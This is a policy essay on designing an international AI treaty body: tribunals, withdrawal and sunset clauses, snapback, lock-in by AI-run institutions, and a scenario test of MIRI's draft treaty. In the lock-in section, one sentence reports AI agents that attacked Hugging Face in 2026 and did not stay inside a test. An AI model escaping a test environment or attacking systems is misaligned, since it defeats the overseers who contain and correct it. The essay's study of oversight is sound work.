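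The United Arab Emirates arrested Pîrlog in June 2025 at France's request, according to Gulf News' *UAE arrests fugitive Vitalie Pîrlog in cross-border corruption case*. Benin Web TV's *Vitalie Pirlog, former Moldovan minister, extradited from the United Arab Emirates* reported that he was extradited to France in July and placed under formal investigation. The claims against him remain allegations. The Moldovan news agency IPN retracted its claims that he had created a loophole in Interpol's system and taken money from suspects, and said there was no evidence for the payments.

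Honest reviewers could have believed the same false papers, whatever the French courts decide about Pîrlog. An AI tribunal could make this mistake with a forged safety test, so it would need investigators who can check documents with the people who supposedly issued them. The tribunal should also reopen a case if important evidence turns out to be false.

Another weakness is that the countries that request Interpol notices also elect the people who decide whether those notices are lawful. The General Assembly was due to fill all seven seats at its Hong Kong meeting, which ended on 3 December 2026, according to *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* (2026). McHenry had urged members to choose candidates for their expertise, work ethic and integrity. But a government that often loses cases has a reason to prefer more lenient reviewers.

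For an AI tribunal, a committee of senior judges from different legal systems could choose a shortlist, and the full assembly could elect judges from it. Judges would serve a single nine-year term, with staggered starting dates. Assigning cases to random panels would also make corruption harder. If two of seven judges are corrupt, a single randomly chosen judge will be corrupt 29% of the time, but the two will form a majority on a random panel of three only 14% of the time (5 of the 35 possible panels). If all seven judges hear the appeal, the two corrupt judges cannot decide it alone.

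The tribunal should not investigate its own members. The external auditors could check how it assigns cases, whether judges declare their interests and whether some parties wait much longer than others. If the auditors found evidence of misconduct, a temporary panel of judges from national supreme courts could hear the case. The assembly could remove a judge only if the panel had found serious misconduct and a majority of all assembly members voted for removal. The same panel could hear complaints against the auditors, so neither the tribunal nor the auditors would make the final decision about the other.

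## Making the body possible to leave, reform or close

Courts and auditors can correct individual abuses, but they are of little help once a bloc has captured the council. States then need a way to leave the body, reform it or close it. Easy exit lets a state withdraw just before it breaks the rules, but a bad body becomes permanent if no one can leave. A treaty can't simply reserve exit for states that the body has treated unfairly, because a government that wants to train a forbidden model will claim unfair treatment too.

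### Withdrawal clauses

| Treaty | How a state leaves | How long the treaty lasts |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | 25 years at first, without limit since 1995 |
| CWC | 90 days' notice, for the same kind of reason | Without limit |
| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after at least four years under its limits | Without limit |
| New START | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Ten years, extended once by five |
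| EU treaties | Up to two years of negotiation, which all members can agree to extend | Without limit |
| UN Charter | No clause; Indonesia walked out in 1965 and returned in 1966 | Without limit |

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* allows a state to leave if it decides that events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The state must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it can leave even if they don't accept the explanation.

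In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It claimed that it had served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993 and didn't need to give any more, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). In February the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for continuing to breach its inspection agreement. The NPT's members issued no joint statement on the withdrawal, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea also kept the reactor and the spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring.

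A state that left an AI treaty would likewise keep its chips. Running at 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the MIRI ban's threshold. A state that expelled inspectors on the day it gave notice could finish three runs of that size before its three-month notice period ended. The notice period therefore protects other states only if inspections continue until its last day.

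Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. In September 2026, 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal under Article X. They argued that the treaty had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack and that inspections had become a cover for spying, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. By November, Iran's leaders were intensely debating the question, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said that bills were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). Leaving would be a reasonable defence if inspectors really had spied for Iran's enemies, but it would also be the natural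 first step towards a bomb.

An AI treaty could use evidence to distinguish the two motives for leaving. The normal notice period would be twelve months, but it would fall to two months if the tribunal found that the body had seriously misused its powers against the departing state. Expelling inspectors before the notice period ended would count as a breach, and the other members would stop selling the state chips that day. Chips it had bought as a member would remain subject to inspection for as long as they worked.

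A determined government could ignore that last duty, as North Korea would have done. Chips that need updates signed by several states would make the duty much easier to enforce, because the other states could refuse to authorise large training runs after one withdrew. But a hostile majority could also threaten an honest member with the loss of its data centres.

### The deadline of 1995

During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, some of the countries that would have to forgo nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to bind themselves forever. The treaty therefore called for a conference 25 years after it took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

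The nuclear powers wanted an unlimited extension, and the deadline let other states ask for something in return. In May 1995 the conference approved the extension without a vote, as part of a package. According to America's Best History, which reprints the decision, the package also included new procedures for reviewing the treaty, the goal of a complete ban on nuclear testing, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Indonesia and several other states had proposed rolling 25-year periods, which would have kept a deadline in place.

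The states that accepted these promises had little means of enforcing them afterwards. The test ban is still not in force, and a conference on the Middle East planned for 2012 never took place. In 2015 a dispute over that conference prevented the NPT's members from agreeing on a review of the treaty. The next review, in 2022, failed because Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the president of the latest conference withdrew an eight-page draft in May 2026 after four weeks, mainly because of a sentence about Iran.

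Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that reviews should not focus on regional disputes. That might produce more agreed documents, but it would not give members a stronger reason to do what they promise in them. When a review fails, the treaty continues with what experts in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) call "diminished legitimacy", and the nuclear powers can tolerate that. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy six months after the conference.

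The deadline was probably a weaker bargaining tool than it looked, because most countries without nuclear weapons also wanted the treaty to survive. With rolling periods, though, they would have had another chance to bargain in 2020. The treaty would have faced some risk then, but less than the failed reviews suggest, because the reviews needed consensus and the 1995 extension needed only a majority.

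### Sunset clauses and the default outcome

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless members vote to renew it. This means that members who want to keep the power have to win a vote, rather than those who want to end it. The result of a deadlock is called the default outcome, and which states it favours depends on the rules.

| What happens if nobody wins a vote | Whom it helps | Example |
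|---|---|---|
| The rule continues | Those content with the present position | The NPT since 1995 |
| The rule ends | Those it restrains | New START |
| An earlier restriction returns | Those who want the restriction | UN sanctions on Iran |

New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT conference's draft had called on the two countries to negotiate one, but diplomats removed that call, according to Geo News. A sunset clause on an essential limit is therefore dangerous if the treaty provides no replacement.

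Frequent renewal votes can still filter out abusive powers. In the invented council of 20, each member backs a necessary power with probability 0.8 and an abusive one with probability 0.4. If a power lapses every year unless at least 11 members renew it, a necessary power has about a 97% chance of surviving ten votes (0.9974¹⁰). An abusive one has a 13% chance of surviving the first vote and a 0.2% chance of surviving three. Requiring 14 votes would be a mistake, because the necessary power would then have only a 40% chance of surviving all ten.

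The calculation assumes that members decide afresh each year. A bloc with 11 seats would renew its own power every time, so annual votes are useful only if council elections can break up that majority.

Renewal can become a habit as well. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the two chambers and the president could not agree. Before an AI council votes to renew a power, it should therefore receive a public account of every use of that power, including the uses that turned out to be mistakes.

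### How snapback got around the veto

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 combined a sunset clause with an unusual default outcome. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore required a vote to keep the sanctions lifted, not to restore them. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). If the Council didn't adopt a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

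France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Under the ordinary procedure, nine votes would have been just enough to impose sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed them. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed a week later by the same margin, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

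The mechanism was also due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, so a notice given after about 18 September would have come too late. This put pressure on the Europeans to act before then, even though diplomacy was continuing.

Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but not every state accepted them. Russia and China say the sanctions ended permanently when the resolution expired. They also argue that the Western states had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. The United States met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt. A treaty with such a mechanism needs to specify who may use it, whether a state that has broken its own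 obligations still can, and which court decides disputes over its use.

The committee that supervises the sanctions still had no chair in September 2026 and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations, but its mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although eleven members supported it. A Russian veto had ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in the same way in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. The sanctions had a default outcome that protected them from a veto, but this protection did not extend to the monitors. An AI treaty should let coercive powers lapse easily but keep its monitoring going unless a large majority decides to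 end it.

### A snapback against the body itself

Founders could use the same reversal to restrain a dangerous power of the body, such as the power to halt training runs:

1. The tribunal, or any five states from at least two regions, certifies that officials have seriously misused the power.
2. The council has 30 days to vote on a motion to keep it.
3. If the motion gets fewer than 11 of the 20 votes, the body loses the power until the council adopts a remedy that the tribunal accepts.

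In the forty-state example, the outvoted countries could have started this procedure as soon as the bloc began delaying their companies' licences, but they would still have lost the vote if the bloc had a stable majority. To guard against this, the treaty could bar any state from voting on the motion if the tribunal had named it as a beneficiary of the misuse.

Nobody should be able to veto the motion. If the United States and China had vetoes, either could remove the power by finding four allies to make a complaint. A state that was about to be caught would also be tempted to use the procedure to delay inspections, so inspections should continue while the council decides, and any pause already in force should run to its normal end.

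### How often international organisations die

International organisations often come to an end, so a bad one would not necessarily last forever. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) counted 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Some closed formally or when their treaties expired, and wars between members destroyed others. A later article from the same research, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies external shocks as a leading cause.

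Many surviving organisations do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, found that about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 were active, 38% were "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their goals, and 10% were essentially dead. Gray also found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently. The two studies' death rates are not comparable, because the other study covers every kind of organisation over two centuries, including both world wars.

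These figures are only partly reassuring. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that large organisations close much less often than small ones, and that only 21 large ones have closed since 1815. The studies also don't show that members usually close the organisations that do harm, and an outside shock may just as easily close a useful one.

An AI body may be more likely to become a zombie than a tyranny. That would also be dangerous, because governments might rely on certificates from inspectors who had stopped checking. Gray has since proposed judging an organisation's health by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record. An AI treaty could apply this by requiring the assembly to hold a special session if the number of inspections fell below half its five-year average, on whether to repair the body, merge it with another or close it.

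States can also force reform by leaving. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members withdraws. When the leading power in a region leaves, however, the organisation tends to survive, and the leading power often returns after reforms. This shows how much influence large states have, but a small country's departure would rarely cause concern. The treaty could therefore require a reform conference whenever a fifth of the members gave notice of withdrawal within two years.

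### Could AI make an institution permanent?

All these organisations depended on people, who retire, quarrel and lose interest. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could end this dependence. "Lock-in" means that a feature of the world, such as an institution's goals, becomes fixed for a very long time.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if the world's main powers gave it the means to defend itself. Computers can store a detailed description of those goals in many places and correct copying errors almost perfectly. The AI systems could then check one another for changes and restart from an earlier copy if they found any.

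This requires engineers to build AI systems that reliably follow the goals they are given. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did not reliably stay inside a test. An institution can also lose the meaning of a rule even if it keeps the words. The exact wording of a limit on "training" would not settle whether it covers a method that somebody invents a century later. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest consulting stored minds, such as computer emulations of human brains, about new cases, but nobody knows how to make one.

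The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that the chance of affecting the future usually shrinks quickly as the period gets longer. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts about millions of years. But his argument concerns the choices people ordinarily face, and he allows for exceptions. An institution with worldwide enforcement, designed to resist change, could well be one.

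Designers don't have to settle this, because a body that nobody could close for fifty years would be bad enough. AI could bring that about much sooner by removing the usual causes of decline. The organisations Gray studied declined when they couldn't attract good staff, but a body that used AI systems for monitoring and enforcement would need few staff. It would also need less money, so members could not easily weaken it by withholding funds. Like a dictator served by obedient AI systems, it would not depend on finding willing successors.

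The safest response is to make the body's automated parts expire first. The keys that authorise its software could stop working every six months unless officials from several states renewed them in person. Its AI systems should have no access to those keys, the budget or election systems. National regulators should also rehearse doing the body's essential work without it, so that members are not afraid to shut it down.

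### A renewal schedule

The following schedule is for the invented council of 20, under a treaty that takes effect on 1 January 2030.

| Power | Lapses after | Who can renew it | What remains if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of one training run | 14 days | The tribunal, once | The host state's power to stop the run |
| Joint sanctions on a member | 6 months | The council, with 11 votes | Each state's right to refuse to sell chips |
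| The director-general's authority to order pauses | 12 months | The council, with 11 votes | Pauses that the council itself orders |
| Searches for undeclared chips | 3 years | A majority of the full assembly | Inspection of declared data centres |
| The ban on large training runs | 15 years | A fresh treaty, ratified by parliaments | The last limits, frozen for two years |
| Counting chips and collecting accident reports | Never | No renewal needed | Not applicable |

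The body would also need a new treaty to gain power over any technology the founders did not name. Fifteen years is a guess about when the ban will no longer be needed. The founders could also let the ban end earlier if stated conditions are met, as the MIRI draft proposes, and keep the fifteen-year date as a final limit.

Voting early on whether to renew the director-general's authority to order pauses would help avoid a gap. The authority would lapse on 31 December 2030, so the staff would publish a list of every pause by 1 September and the council would vote by 1 October. If the vote were tied at ten to ten, the members would have almost three months to negotiate before a second vote in December. If that vote also failed, the authority would end at midnight on 31 December, but a pause ordered on 28 December would still run until 11 January.

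From then on, the director-general would have to ask the council for each pause, and the council would have to answer within 48 hours. National laws against large training runs would stay in force, so a dangerous run would still be illegal, and inspectors would keep reporting. In an emergency, the lapse could delay a pause by up to two days, which could be serious. Eleven members could restore the authority at any time.

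The ban needs much more time because parliaments are slow. Negotiators would meet in 2040 and aim to finish a text by the end of 2041, leaving three years for ratification. If too few states had ratified by the end of 2044, the old limits would continue for two years, but the council could not tighten them or add new ones. The treaty should allow this extension only once, because otherwise states that liked the old terms could keep them indefinitely by refusing to negotiate.

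Most of these powers should expire on different dates, so that one dispute cannot stop them all at once. But separate dates would take away the leverage that a single deadline gave weaker states in 1995. Founders could restore some of it by reviewing access to safe AI models in the same year as the ban. Countries that had not received the access the advanced states promised could then withhold ratification.

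Closing the whole body should take a two-thirds vote of the assembly, with majorities among both the countries that host AI developers and those that do not. The founders can plan what happens next, as the six founders of the European Coal and Steel Community did when they gave their 1951 treaty a life of fifty years. When it expired in 2002, the European Community took over its work and assets. A poorly timed closure can leave a gap. Cocom, the Western group that restricted exports of military technology to communist countries, closed in March 1994, and national export controls covered the time until its successor began work in 1996.

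An AI body that closed would have to dispose of more dangerous assets. It should hand the chip register to its successor, or to national regulators if it has none, and return borrowed equipment. Technicians from rival states should then watch each other destroy the signing keys and any inspection records that are no longer needed.

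## Testing a complete draft against things that could go wrong

A safeguard that works alone can fail in combination with others. For example, a veto that protects a country from unfair decisions may also let it block an inspection of its own laboratories. A designer can look for such failures by taking a complete treaty, inventing unwelcome events, and checking who could respond under its articles. The MIRI draft of November 2025 suits this test because Scher and colleagues wrote out fifteen articles and explained their choices. They offer it as an illustration for governments to negotiate over. MIRI wrote in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that "we possibly made some foolish mistakes" in an earlier version.

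### Who governs under the MIRI draft

The draft creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, appoints the director-general and approves challenge inspections, but only if all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, checking how owners use them, testing models and deciding which research to restrict. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

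The director-general heads the technical body for four years, and the council can renew the term once or recall the director-general early. Both council members must agree to a recall, so either can keep in office a director-general the other wants to dismiss. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can issue orders that change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. These orders lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them.

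Other countries have no vote. The council may invite some of them to its discussions, but there is no assembly of all parties and no court. A developer in Nairobi planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

The earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was much closer to the OPCW. All parties would meet every year, with one vote each, and elect ten of the council's 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, without vetoes. According to MIRI's *Article III*, two-thirds of this council could dismiss the director-general.

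Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council partly for speed. They also argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI. They expect other powerful states may join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves more doubt about this, describing the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two countries.

Adding members would slow the council down, because each new member would get a veto. If each member independently has an 80% chance of backing a necessary change, the chance that all of them back it is 64% with two members, 33% with five and less than 4% with fifteen. The council therefore can't become much more representative unless it stops requiring consensus.

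### Disputes, force and the end of the ban

Any party can complain that another has broken the agreement. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can judge the case. It can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A party may take these actions alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It must keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it can find against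 the attacker only by consensus, and no article stops a council member from voting on its own attack.

A challenge inspection therefore needs both council members to agree, while an air strike can go ahead without either's agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules deter cheats and may prevent misuse. They chose short deadlines for disputes, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. These are good reasons to regulate force, but they don't explain why force should be easier to authorise than an inspection.

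The treaty has no end date. The council must hold a review conference of all parties every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change anything. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the ban:

- Researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals) for a period of years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
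- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored AI project is in place and proceeds cautiously.

Governments might add conditions for lifting the ban, such as ones about unemployment or the concentration of power. But the conditions appear only in the draft's explanation, not in its fifteen articles. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban before any condition was met, and either could keep it in place after all of them were. The draft sets no fixed end date because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. According to the explanation, a five-year pause might not be enough, and leaders could still end a longer one early.

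### Six scenarios

| What goes wrong | Who could respond | Who could block the response | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method needs few chips | The director-general, by tightening the limits | Either council member | Immediately on paper, months later in practice |
| The council members collude | Nobody inside the treaty, though a country can leave | The two members, who oversee the departure | After 12 months |
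| The director-general repeats emergency orders | Either council member, by veto | The other member can prevent a dismissal | Unclear whether a veto works before day 30 |
| One member vetoes a necessary change | The director-general, with a thirty-day order | The same member | Immediately, but only for thirty days |
| Inspection data leak | The victim's government, by complaining | A council member that is responsible | Explanation in five days, with no guaranteed remedy |
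| A member leaves | The technical body and the remaining council members | The departing state, by refusing to cooperate | Within 12 months |

#### A method that needs few chips

Suppose a laboratory in Brazil finds a way to train a dangerous model with 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about 18 hours. The method does not use machine learning. The treaty still applies, because Scher and colleagues defined AI broadly to stop researchers from escaping the rules by switching methods.

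But the run is too small for the laboratory to be required to report it, and the technical body is allowed to test only models from declared training. The body would probably learn of this run from an intelligence agency or an informant. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that even when inspectors know about an activity, they may have trouble telling whether it is dangerous.

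The director-general could lower the limits on training and cluster size on the day of the warning. But the draft doesn't specify how quickly owners must move their clusters into declared facilities. If they got 120 days, as they do at the start of the treaty, the emergency order would lapse three months before they had to comply. If someone had already copied the model, new training limits would not stop people from using it. The authors admit that controls on running finished models would be more invasive, and that their agreement would not hold up if a different approach needed far fewer chips.

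#### The two members against everyone else

Suppose the United States and China decide to keep other countries dependent on their models. Their inspectors refuse training runs elsewhere and need not give reasons. The two countries allow runs above the ban's limit at home as special exceptions, which the director-general they appointed declares safe. They can block any transfer of chip-making equipment and cap the world's production of AI chips. If chips with remote off-switches exist by then, the council can also disable chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

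The two countries could also rewrite the treaty. They would have to send the other parties the proposed amendment with an explanation, but it would take effect as soon as they both agreed, and no other country would have to ratify it. The other parties could complain to the council, speak at the review conference or recommend an amendment that the council may ignore. They couldn't withhold money, because only council members pay for the regular budget.

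Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be in an even weaker position. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without joining, as it does with the NPT. It would then accept inspections but have no right to file a complaint, because the draft gives that right only to parties.

The other countries are protected mainly because the United States and China seldom agree, and they lose that protection if both powers want to keep newcomers out of the industry.

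#### Thirty-day orders without end

The draft sets no limit on how often the director-general can issue an emergency order, so 49 consecutive 30-day orders could cover a whole four-year term. The draft also doesn't define "security risk". A council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a veto would end an emergency order at once or only stop it from continuing after day 30.

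Suppose the director-general lowers the ban's threshold to 10²¹ FLOP while a university is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run, which was legal and needed no approval the day before, is now over the limit. Under the draft, unauthorised training over the limit is presumed to aim at superintelligence, and another country could cite that presumption to justify a protective action. Bombing the university would still violate the proportionality requirement, but the draft gives the university no time to stop the run before the presumption applies.

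An emergency order could also loosen a limit. The director-general might raise the ban's threshold for thirty days, claiming that defenders urgently needed a better model to stop a cyberattack. Thirty days would be enough for a data centre with 100,000 H100s to train a model with 100 times the computation normally allowed, and the owner would keep the model after the order lapsed.

#### A veto on a necessary change

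Suppose the technical body finds that models trained with 10²³ FLOP have become dangerous. The director-general lowers the training limit to that level, and China agrees to keep it there. The United States refuses because the change would stop work at a leading American company, so the old limit returns on day 31.

An honest director-general would then reissue the order, because that is the only way around the veto. A simple ban on repeated orders would therefore leave an honest director-general powerless as well as stopping a dishonest one.

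The United States could also veto a challenge inspection of a secret American data centre. China would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites. If they convinced China that the data centre was training a superintelligence, China could claim the right to attack even though it could not order an inspection. The veto, which is intended to reassure the United States, could therefore make China more likely to use force.

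The earlier version avoided this deadlock by letting a majority of the members present and voting decide on an emergency change if the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours. But only ten of the 15 members had to attend, so six governments could have confirmed a limit for the whole world.

#### A leak of inspection data

The technical body would keep a register of the location, type and number of chips in every declared cluster, with serial numbers where available. It would also see the code and data for every reported training run. Inspectors may not take storage devices out of a training facility, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. The draft places no specific limits on how the two countries use that information.

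If an American agency passed a French company's training methods to a competitor in California, France could complain and would get an explanation within five days. The United States could then block any finding against itself. The draft doesn't require anyone to tell the company about the leak or compensate it.

The duty to share everything also conflicts with the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The draft cancels any contract that would prevent them from reporting a violation, and offers them asylum. Officials may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Yet if a Chinese engineer gives their name when reporting a secret data centre to the technical body, it must pass everything it receives, including the name, to the Chinese government. The engineer could report anonymously, but investigators might then be unable to ask further questions.

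Scher and colleagues chose full sharing because they believe the United States and China will each insist on checking compliance independently. In the earlier version, the agency would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

#### A member that leaves

A party can withdraw for the same kind of reason as under the NPT, but must give 12 months' notice. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable all its chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the precedents they readily found, but think they are necessary because one country's departure could restart the race to superintelligence. They also considered letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chips, but left this out of the draft.

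A small country might comply, but if the United States gave notice, it would probably refuse to dismantle the data centres that its companies and public services rely on. The other parties could then impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force against a nuclear power. The draft also doesn't specify whether the United States would keep its veto during the notice period. If it did, it could block the technical body's decisions about its own chips.

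Once the United States had left, China would be the only council member and could amend the treaty alone, unless the two had agreed to add other members. A country that left because the council had mistreated it would have to give up its chips on the same terms as one that wanted to cheat, so leaving is also a poor remedy for collusion.

### Repairs and their costs

| Weakness | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
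| Emergency orders can loosen limits and can be repeated | Let them only tighten limits, and require an independent scientific panel to approve any repeat within six months | A mistaken panel could let a dangerous limit return |
| A single veto restores an outdated limit | Keep a tighter limit for a year if the panel supports it, unless both council members reject it | A great power could be bound against its will and might leave |
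| An emergency order can turn legal work into a violation overnight | Give existing runs 48 hours to pause before any penalty or presumption applies | A dangerous run could continue for two more days |
| A member can veto an inspection of itself | Remove its vote on its own sites | With two members, one rival could order inspections of the other |
| Two countries can amend the treaty for everyone | Require ratification if a third of the other parties object within 60 days | Useful amendments could take years |
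| The United States and China receive all inspection data | Share chip counts and findings, but keep training code and informants' names sealed | Each would trust the technical body less and spy more |
| A country can attack without outside approval | Require a request for inspection first, unless the danger is only hours away | The attacker loses surprise and may expose its sources |
| Leaving costs a mistreated state its chips | Let it keep them under inspection if an outside tribunal confirms the mistreatment | A cheat that deceived the tribunal would keep its hardware |
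| The council could shrink to one member | Name five reserve members in advance, who join on the day either power gives notice | Negotiators must agree on the five before they can sign |
| The conditions for ending the ban are not binding | Put them in an article and let the panel certify them | Conditions written now may not suit later technology |

The first two repairs depend on each other. Suppose the director-general lowers a limit on 1 March and the panel has three weeks to report. If the panel confirms the danger on 22 March, the new limit lasts for a year unless both council members reject it. If the panel disagrees, the order lapses on 31 March, and the director-general can't reissue it before September without persuading the panel. This lets an honest director-general get past a single veto without letting a dishonest one rule by emergency order.

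Inspections without a veto would be difficult for the United States and China to accept. The draft already gives some protection against harassment by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country and requiring both sides to approve the inspectors. But both countries might still refuse to sign a treaty without any vetoes, even if it were fairer.

The founders could start with repairs that take little control from either power. For example, they could allow emergency orders to tighten limits but never loosen them, give runs already under way time to pause, seal informants' names, and choose reserve members for the council.

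They could also rehearse the scenarios before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their agreement that begins with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs, and later test their verification methods. Officials could act out a leak or a vetoed inspection during that testing period.

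### *A Narrow Path* and independent regulators

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years and relies much more on national governments. In the first phase, countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. International institutions would follow in the second phase. National regulators, free from political interference, could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

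Critics object that China's political system does not allow regulators this independence. Chinese regulators work under political direction and have enforced AI rules unevenly, through occasional campaigns. Local officials also gain growth and prestige when an AI company in their region succeeds. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

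China's civil nuclear regulators also belong to ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they work alongside IAEA inspectors, so the objection doesn't show that China would break a treaty. An AI treaty could similarly require competent regulators and results that outsiders can check, without requiring the regulators to be independent.

The MIRI draft takes this approach to large training runs by requiring an American inspector to approve each one in China. But for restricted research, it relies on each country's own agency to punish violations. The draft adds interviews and auditors from the United States and China, but foreigners would have a hard time finding a few researchers working on ordinary computers. The objection to *A Narrow Path* therefore also applies to this part of the draft.

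A similar problem affects emergency shutdowns. Under *A Narrow Path*, the developer or the company that supplies its computing power could be called on to shut down a dangerous model. One reader commented that either company might hesitate because a shutdown would be so expensive. The reader suggested giving the regulator the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly. That would remove the company's reason to delay, but a politically controlled regulator might refuse to shut down a national champion's model, or shut down a model from a company whose owner had criticised the government.

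China's incentive to stay in a treaty could also weaken as its own factories improve and it needs foreign chips less. The MIRI draft is vulnerable to this because it uses access to chips and chip-making equipment to persuade countries to join.

### A checklist for other drafts

A reader can test any other proposal by answering each question below with an office, an article number and a number of days. If no article gives an answer, the reader should assume that the most powerful country involved will decide.

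The most important questions depend on the design. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and company governance. The first question for that design is what happens when two institutes disagree about the same model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the NPT and the CWC, so the reader should check whether it also repeats their weaknesses, such as inspections that no state dares to request.

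1. If a dangerous model needs a thousandth of the expected computation, who would find out, and who could act?
2. How long does an emergency order last? Can the same person repeat it, or use it to loosen a limit?
3. If the council deadlocks, which rule applies, and who benefits from it?
4. Can a government block an inspection or a finding that concerns itself?
5. What could the two most powerful members do to the others if they agreed?
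6. Who can dismiss the body's leader, and could a single ally prevent it?
7. Who receives inspection data, what may they use it for, and who must tell the victims of a leak?
8. Does an attack need more agreement than an inspection?
9. Can an injured person or company reach an independent judge before the damage becomes permanent?
10. Would the rules still work if national regulators took orders from politicians?
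11. What does a country lose by leaving, and does it lose less if the body has mistreated it?
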